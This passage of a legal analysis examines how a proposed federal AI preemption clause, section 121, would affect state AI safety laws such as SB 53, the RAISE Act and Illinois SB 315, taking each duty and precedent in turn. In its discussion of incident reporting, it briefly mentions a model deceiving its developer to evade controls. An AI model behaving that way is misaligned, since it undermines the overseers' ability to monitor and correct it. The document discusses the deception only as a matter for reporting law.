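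The condition on the savings clause also applies to laws of general applicability. Suppose a court held a developer negligent for the training data of a chatbot that had encouraged a suicide. The case would involve mental health and a duty about training, and the developer could argue that the duty was new. Ball plainly did not want to preempt such suits. He favors tort law over licensing in his findings, and another section of his draft sets out how courts should weigh a developer's control over a model in common-law suits. A sentence protecting common-law remedies, like the one in section 121, would remove the doubt.

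Bullock would change the ban's subject matter but keep a version of the bargain. He would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress displaces state laws on auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risk and replaces them with federal duties on the same matters. The Federal Railroad Safety Act has wording that could do this. It lets states regulate until the federal government issues a rule "covering the subject matter" of the state requirement. In *CSX v. Easterwood* (1993), a woman sued after a train killed her husband at a crossing in Georgia. The Supreme Court held that a federal rule must do more than touch on a subject to "cover" it. Federal speed limits displaced her claim that the train was going too fast, but her claim about inadequate warning devices at the crossing could proceed.

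With that wording in section 121, the training rule would be preempted for the large developers, because the federal duties would already require them to publish a safety framework. A state rule on how small companies train small models would survive, since no federal duty covers those companies. The sale rule's survival would depend on whether a federal audit of a company's safeguards covers the same matter as a state's weapons test, which is easier to decide from the audit rules than from the word "specifically".

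Smaller changes would deal with fine-tuning and internal use. Limiting the ban to a "frontier model", a term the draft already defines, would exclude most hospitals and shops that fine-tune a model. Adding "to a third party" to section 121's definition of deployment would leave internal use to the federal government, while adding "including by the developer's own staff, except for testing" would leave it to the states.

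## Which state AI safety rules would survive

Most state AI laws impose several duties, and section 121 would displace only some of them. California's SB 53, for example, requires a company to plan for disasters before it releases a model and forbids the company to punish an employee who reports a danger. A judge would have to consider each duty separately. Under the narrow reading, the judge would look at the duty's text; under the middle reading, its main function; and under the broad reading, also its practical effect on how companies develop models.

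SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). Most of the law's duties begin in January 2027, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026), which dates the signing to 7 July.

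### The sponsors' list and the "federalized" laws

When the draft came out, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan sorted state laws into three groups. It expected the draft to preempt California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarks. It expected the draft to "federalize" the three state frontier laws. It expected the third group to survive, made up of rules on what happens after deployment, common-law remedies, and general laws on subjects such as civil rights, labor, copyright and sexual images of children.

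Analysts thought the frontier laws were at risk, although that list could suggest they were safe. The Future of Privacy Forum thought the clause would affect the frontier laws most, and DLA Piper named all three as laws it could preempt. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* instead cited Trahan's office and picked out the training-data law as perhaps the most notable one to be preempted.

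The text supports the analysts' reading, because the ban has no exception for state laws that Congress replaces with federal duties. Federalizing SB 53 would mean that California could no longer fine a company under it, but the state's attorney general could opt in and sue under sections 111 and 112 of the draft.

That right is weaker than the one it would replace. Under the U.S. House draft, a state attorney general must normally notify the federal government before suing, and cannot sue a company over a violation that the U.S. attorney general is already pursuing. If the federal government sues after the state does, the state's case has to wait. The federal duties would also start later than the ban. Large developers would have a year to publish their first safety frameworks, and the federal center that receives incident reports would have 180 days to set up a way to submit them.

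The analysts and the sponsors both discuss each frontier law as a whole, but parts of those laws would have a good chance of surviving.

### Results for each rule

The results below take account of the savings provisions, which the earlier table of invented rules left out.

| State rule | What the duty attaches to | Narrow | Middle | Broad | Deciding question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315) | Assessing and limiting a model's risks, mostly before release | Displaced | Displaced | Displaced | Little doubt, because it matches the draft's definition of development |
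| Release report: product facts | Releasing a model | Stands | Stands | Stands | Does a report due by the day of release concern an activity "upon" deployment? |
| Release report: risk assessments | Releasing a model, but describing earlier tests | Uncertain | Probably displaced | Probably displaced | Does a duty to report on testing regulate testing? |
| Incident reports | Harm or loss of control | Stands | Stands for deployed models, uncertain for others | Same as middle | Had the company deployed the model when the incident happened? |
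| Internal-use risk reports | A company's own use of its models | Probably stands | Probably stands | Probably stands | Does internal use count as deployment? |
| Whistleblower protection | Treatment of employees | Stands | Probably stands | Probably stands | Is retaliation an act "with respect to" a model? |
| Annual audit (SB 315) | Compliance with the other duties | Mostly displaced | Mostly displaced | Mostly displaced | What is left to audit without the framework? |
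| AB 2013, training-data summaries | Offering a system, but describing its training | Uncertain | Probably displaced | Probably displaced | Does a duty to describe training regulate it? |
| SB 942, watermarks | What a system produces | Stands | Stands | Probably stands | Can a company add the mark without retraining? |
| California privacy rule on training decision tools | Use of personal data in training | Probably displaced | Probably displaced | Probably displaced | Does the court judge the training item alone? |
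| Texas's TRAIGA | Building or distributing systems for forbidden purposes | Mostly stands | Mostly stands | Mostly stands | Does building a system include training its model? |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Tools for important decisions about people | Mostly stands | Mostly stands | Uncertain | Does the duty fall on a company as a maker of models? |
| Idaho's chatbot law | Offering a chatbot to the public | Stands | Stands | Probably stands | Can an operator comply without retraining? |
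| Negligence, product liability, fraud and discrimination law | Everyone, or every employer or seller | Stands | Stands | Stands | Do the savings provisions cover the claim? |
| Crimes involving sexual images of children | Making, holding or sharing the images | Stands | Stands | Stands | Does the offense single out model training? |
| Land-use and energy rules for data centers | Buildings, power and water | Stands | Stands | Stands | Does the rule depend on what the computers are doing? |
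| Conditions on state purchases | What the state buys | Probably stands | Probably stands | Probably stands | Is the state buying a product or punishing conduct? |

### SB 53, duty by duty

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides which capabilities would be dangerous, how it tests models for them, and how the results affect its decision to release a model. Under the draft, nearly the same activity counts as development. Bullock notes that some of section 111's transparency provisions copy SB 53 almost word for word, so the sponsors evidently thought they were moving one subject from state to federal law.

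California's best defence is that SB 53 lets each company write its own rules. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with a framework that covers its practices only cursorily. But *Northwest v. Ginsberg*, the case of the expelled frequent flyer, distinguished promises a company chooses to make from duties a state imposes, and SB 53 requires companies to make the promise. If a company published a framework voluntarily and lied in it, the state could still sue for deception under a general consumer-protection law, as the smokers did in *Altria*.

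The next duty arises at release. By the time a developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a report on it. Part of the report covers product facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. The second savings provision protects rules on "offering" and "distribution", and those facts are about the product on offer. (A company could object that a report due before or at release comes slightly before deployment, but nobody writes up a release date as part of training a model.)

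Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. This duty still arises at release, but it concerns earlier testing and depends on the framework, because the company carried out the assessments under it. In *Omega*, the Fourth Circuit displaced a consumer-protection claim that rested entirely on a preempted email statute, and a developer could make the same argument about this half of its report.

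Incident-reporting rules are easier to defend. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and state definitions of such incidents generally require actual harm, such as death or injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Most such harm will involve models already deployed. The state laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, which a developer might discover during training. A duty to report this deception would not control how the company trains the model, so it would survive under the narrow reading. A judge using the middle reading might ask whether the report's main purpose is to supervise unreleased models. If the duty were preempted, no federal duty would replace it, because the federal draft's definition of an incident omits this kind of deception.

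SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. Section 121 omits the words "to a third party", which suggests that it treats internal use as deployment, in which case the duty would survive. If the duty were lost, section 111 of the draft would not replace it, because that section tells the federal center to set up a confidential channel for such reports but does not require developers to send any.

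The whistleblower provision protects employees who work on catastrophic risk. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public safety, even if the company has broken no law. Trahan's office listed whistleblower standards among those that would move to the federal level. But section 121 defines development as acts "with respect to an artificial intelligence model", and firing someone is an act with respect to an employee. A developer would answer that the provision binds only companies that train frontier models, but that shows whom the law targets, not what it regulates, as with the health-benefits law that in practice affected only Walmart.

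Section 113 of the draft protects only employees who report violations of federal law. Bullock points out that state laws, including California's, already protect those reports, so the federal provision adds little. If a federal ban preempted SB 53's whistleblower protection, an employee who reported a lawful but dangerous project could lose protection.

### Where New York and Illinois differ

The three laws are very similar in scope and substance apart from Illinois's audits, according to DLA Piper (2026), but their smaller differences still affect what would survive. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for incident reports instead of California's 15 days, and they raise the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Both also make large developers keep current information about their ownership and business on file with a state agency. The draft has no equivalent requirement,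 and the Future of Privacy Forum lists the filing among the state mechanisms that the draft would not carry over. The ban would not necessarily displace it, though, because a filing about who owns a company has little to do with developing a model, even if only companies that develop very large models have to make it.

New York's Department of Financial Services, which can make rules under the RAISE Act, would also keep some of its functions. The draft's third savings provision protects state laws that support the exercise of powers the draft grants, including laws on how a state handles the information it receives. The department could therefore keep analyzing incident reports that reached New York through the federal system, but it could no longer write testing rules for developers.

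The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have been a harder case. It forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban that the amended act dropped. Because the ban applied to deployment, the state could have relied on the second savings provision and on Justice Stevens's example of a state banning an unsafe pesticide. A developer would have argued that the ban also regulated development, because evaluating a model before release is part of development and is the only way to find out whether the model poses such a risk.

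Illinois's main addition is an independent audit. From January 2028, developers must hire an outside firm to check annually whether they have complied with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor would spend most of its time on the safety framework. If section 121 displaced the framework, the state might still require an audit of the remaining duties, such as incident reporting, but that audit would be much smaller. The federal draft's sponsors clearly meant to take over auditing, since section 112 creates federal audits.

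Bullock thinks the federal audit rule would be better than the Illinois one. In Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the statute requires only that audits follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". It gives no state agency explicit power to write stricter rules, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy on their clients. Under Section 112, federal officials would license the auditors. Displacing the Illinois rule would be a reasonable trade for someone who wants effective audits, at least until the federal audits lapsed.

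SB 315 also stops Illinois cities from regulating AI, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. That provision restricts local governments, not developers, so section 121 would not apply to it. Even if the federal ban allowed some rules on AI services, Chicago could not adopt them.

### Training data, watermarks and privacy

AB 2013 is the law for which the sponsors' view is hardest to reconcile with the draft's wording. Before making a generative AI system or service available to Californians, its developer must post a summary of the training data, including where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. The statute's definition of a developer covers people who build or substantially modify a system for public use, not only those who train models.

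A state defending it would therefore point out that the law is about offering a system, which the second savings provision names. But everything in the summary is about training, and even *Out of Control* concedes that such a duty arguably regulates model development.

Whether a duty to report counts as regulation depends partly on the federal statute. A reporting duty survived section 230 in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. In *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016), Vermont required health insurers and benefit plans to send it data on the claims they paid. But the Supreme Court held 6–2 that ERISA displaced this duty for plans like Liberty Mutual's, because ERISA has its own reporting rules and reporting is central to how it works.

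*Gobeille* helps developers of frontier models more than smaller companies, because the draft would give frontier developers federal reporting duties. AB 2013 has no size threshold, and Trahan's office gave that as a reason for displacing it, since the draft would concentrate reporting on the largest developers and spare open-source projects and startups. That is a clear statement of policy, but *Gobeille* interpreted the broad words "relate to", and section 121 is narrower. A court that used the middle reading would probably still displace AB 2013, because its main function is to expose how companies train their models.

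The sponsors' position on SB 942 is weaker. The law requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to offer a free tool for detecting their own output, let users add a visible label to images, audio and video, and place a hidden marker in that content. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require the licensee to keep the marking function. Trahan's office expected the draft to preempt part of the law, because federal officials would develop voluntary labeling standards instead, but it did not identify which part.

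A company can usually write a marker into a file after a model has produced it, without changing the model's learned parameters. Some techniques add the mark through further training, but the statute lets the provider choose the technique. The licensing duty concerns distribution, which the second savings provision expressly protects. To find preemption, a judge would have to conclude that voluntary federal standards were meant to exclude state ones, a conflict argument that does not appear in section 121.

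California's privacy regulations require a business to assess the risks before it uses personal information to train certain automated tools, including tools that make significant decisions about people. The regulations also require an assessment for selling personal data and processing sensitive data, so the state could argue that the duty is general and training is just one case of it. But a court that judges each provision separately would probably look at the item on training, which names the subject reserved for federal law.

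The heading of the other rule, section 7153, refers to businesses that process personal information to train automated decision tools, but the duty arises later, when a business makes such a tool available to another business. It must then pass on the facts that the other business needs for its own risk assessment. That is a duty to a customer, so the rule has a better chance of surviving than its heading suggests.

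### Texas, Colorado and Idaho

Texas's TRAIGA, in force since January 2026, bans building or deploying AI systems for certain purposes, including encouraging people to harm themselves, intentionally discriminating against a protected group, and producing sexual images of children. Because TRAIGA forbids "developing" such systems, Bullock thinks section 121 would almost certainly preempt it. Out of Control replies that Texas is regulating systems, not models, and that the statute does not let the attorney general seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed.

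The reply is mostly right, but it overlooks people who download a public image model and fine-tune it to produce abuse images. Under the draft, such a person is the developer of a new model, and the forbidden act is the fine-tuning itself. The word "develop" in the Texas statute may therefore be unenforceable against them, though the ban on distributing the result would stand. This gap matters little in practice as long as Texas can prosecute them for the images under its ordinary criminal law.

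Colorado's SB 26-189 imposes duties on businesses that use automated tools to make or guide important decisions about individuals, and on those that develop the tools or components intended for them. Bullock lists the law among those that section 121 would almost certainly preempt, but that could be true only for tool developers that train or fine-tune a model, and even for them the result would depend on the duty. A requirement to tell customers what the tool is for would survive more easily than a requirement to test it for bias before release.

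On the broad reading, ARI's argument that developers can fix bias only in training would put much of the law at risk. The argument is weaker for a duty that a business could meet by having a person review the decision or by not using the tool for that purpose.

Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act shows how a state can stay out of the reserved subject by regulating the "operator", the person who makes a chatbot available to the public. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software, follow a protocol when a user mentions suicide, protect minors, and offer account and privacy tools. A model's developer is not liable when someone else's chatbot breaks these rules. Bullock classes such laws as uncertain, but an operator can add a notice or a link to a crisis line without retraining the model, so most of the act should survive even on the broad reading. ARI's objection is stronger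 against a law that forbids chatbots from ever encouraging self-harm, since no filter catches everything.

### General laws, crimes and data centers

Negligence, product liability, fraud and discrimination law would survive under the first savings provision. A rule made under a general law may need the second one instead. In 2025, California's civil-rights regulators adopted rules that apply the state's ban on job discrimination to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep related records for four years. Because those rules name a technology, a developer could dispute that they are general. They would still survive under the second provision, because they regulate employers' use of finished tools.

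Criminal law on sexual images of children applies to anyone who makes, holds or shares them, including a company that trains models. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public index of images used to train several image generators, pointed to more than 1,000 known images of child abuse. A developer that downloaded them would face the same possession law as anyone else, even though it could obey that law only by filtering its training data. A new offense of training a model on such images would be different, because it would apply to one stage of development. Section 121, unlike the 2025 moratorium, has no exemption for provisions with criminal penalties.

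A state could avoid the problem by making it a crime to use the images for any purpose, which would cover training without naming it.

Rules on data centers are more likely to survive. In 2025 Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the largest cluster of data centers in the world, ended automatic approval of new ones. Texas passed a law the same year requiring new users of 75 megawatts or more to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency. A power cut could interrupt a training run, so a developer might have to change its plans. But the Texas law would have the same effect on a steel mill, and choosing where to put a building is not an act with respect to a model. A state that cut off power only to data centers training very large models would be using the electricity supply to regulate training.

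### The state as a customer

States also buy AI services for schools, hospitals and welfare offices, and a buyer can normally choose what it wants. Under the market-participant doctrine, courts presume that Congress did not mean to stop a state from acting like any other customer. Two Supreme Court cases on labor law mark the doctrine's limits.

In *Boston Harbor* (1993), a Massachusetts water agency was under a court order to clean up the harbor, a project expected to cost $6.1 billion. To avoid delays, it required every contractor to accept an agreement with the building unions that banned strikes for ten years. Federal labor law would have prevented the state from imposing such terms on private projects. The Court held unanimously that the agency could require them on its own project, because private developers make similar agreements to get their buildings finished.

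Wisconsin had lost in *Gould* (1986) after refusing to buy anything for three years from companies that had broken federal labor law three times within five years. The state called this a choice about its own spending. The Court, again unanimous, found that the policy punished companies for breaking labor law and had nothing to do with the quality or price of what the state was buying. A state can also lose the protection by enforcing contract terms in ways that no private customer could. In *American Trucking Associations v. Los Angeles* (2013), the city's port required trucking companies to sign an agreement with rules on parking and signs, and made it a crime for terminals to admit trucks whose owners had not signed. The Court treated the rules as regulation.

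A state hospital system could therefore refuse to buy a diagnostic tool unless the developer had tested the model for errors in older patients. It could probably also ask how the developer trained that model, since a private hospital might ask the same question. But refusing to buy office software from any company that had trained a frontier model without filing a safety plan would be close to the policy in *Gould*, because the condition would have nothing to do with the software.

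The wording of section 121 helps the state a little, because the ban covers a "law or regulation" and a term in a single contract is neither. But a statute ordering every agency to include the term would be a law, and the state would then have to rely on the market-participant doctrine.

### When only part of a law falls

When a judge finds that one duty in a statute is preempted, the rest of the statute does not automatically become invalid. In *Dalton v. Little Rock Family Planning Services* (1996), Arkansas had barred public funding of abortions except to save the mother's life, while federal Medicaid rules also required funding after rape or incest. Lower courts blocked the Arkansas provision completely. The Supreme Court held that this went too far, because the provision could still apply to state programs that received no federal money. Section 121 would also displace state law piecemeal.

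State law determines whether the remaining pieces can stand without the missing one. California's Supreme Court asks whether the valid part is grammatically complete, whether it can work alone, and whether the legislature would have wanted it alone. In 2011 it applied that test to two linked statutes. It upheld the one that abolished the state's redevelopment agencies and struck down the one that would have let them stay open in return for payments. Many legislatures also include a severability clause saying they want the rest of the law to stay in force. In SB 53, the whistleblower provision would easily pass the test. The half of the release report that summarizes risk assessments might not, because it assumes that the framework exists.

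The form of the lawsuit also matters. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), a company mining limestone on federal land in Big Sur sued as soon as the state told it to apply for a permit. The Court assumed that federal law barred states from land-use planning there but let them protect the environment. The company lost, five votes to four, because it had brought a facial challenge. It therefore had to show that any condition the state attached to the permit would be preempted, and the state might have required only environmental safeguards. The majority admitted that the line between planning and environmental rules would not always be clear.

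A developer that challenged all of SB 53 under section 121 would face the same obstacle, since the state could point to incident reports on released models. The developer would do better to challenge only the framework requirement. For the incident rule, it could wait until the state demanded a report on an unreleased model and then bring an as-applied challenge, in which a court decides only whether the law is valid in that situation.

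State duties displaced by the ban would probably become enforceable again when it lapsed. The clause forbids a state to "continue in effect" a law that regulates development, but under *Murphy* Congress cannot order a legislature to repeal anything, so the state law would stay on the books but be unenforceable. The Supreme Court considered a similar situation in *In re Rahrer* (1891). Kansas had banned sales of alcohol, but the Commerce Clause prevented it from applying the ban to liquor shipped from other states in its original packaging. Congress lifted that protection in August 1890, and Kansas arrested a seller the next day. The Court held that the state did not have to pass its law again.

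### Drafting a rule that follows the ban

State legislatures would have considerable room to regulate AI safety during the three years. The safest approach is to base a law on the activities listed in the second savings provision, such as offering, distributing and using a system, and to put the duty on whoever carries them out, as Idaho's law already does. It also helps to specify what a service must not do and let the company choose the method, for the same reasons that favored testing a finished service over testing a bare model.

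If legislators mainly want the public to know how companies manage catastrophic risk, they could require anyone offering a general-purpose AI service in the state to publish an annual statement instead of a framework. The statement would cover how well the live service resists requests for help with weapons, its safeguards, and any incidents. A business that rents its model could comply by testing its own service. A law that barred the sale of any service whose developer lacked a state-approved training plan would be different, because it would regulate developers much as California's pork ban regulated slaughterhouses.

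Putting each duty in its own section would make it easier for a judge to strike one and keep the rest. A legislature could also pass stricter duties now that take effect when the federal ban ends. Such a law would regulate nobody until then, though a developer might argue that passing it during the ban would still "establish" it. In the meantime, the state could hire staff, and developers would know what to expect.

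Careful drafting cannot recover everything a federal ban would remove. SB 53's framework covers unreleased models, while a rule on services applies only once someone offers a service. A state that followed section 121 could learn that a chatbot was dangerous on the day it went on sale, but to learn this earlier, it would depend on the federal government or an employee willing to speak up.
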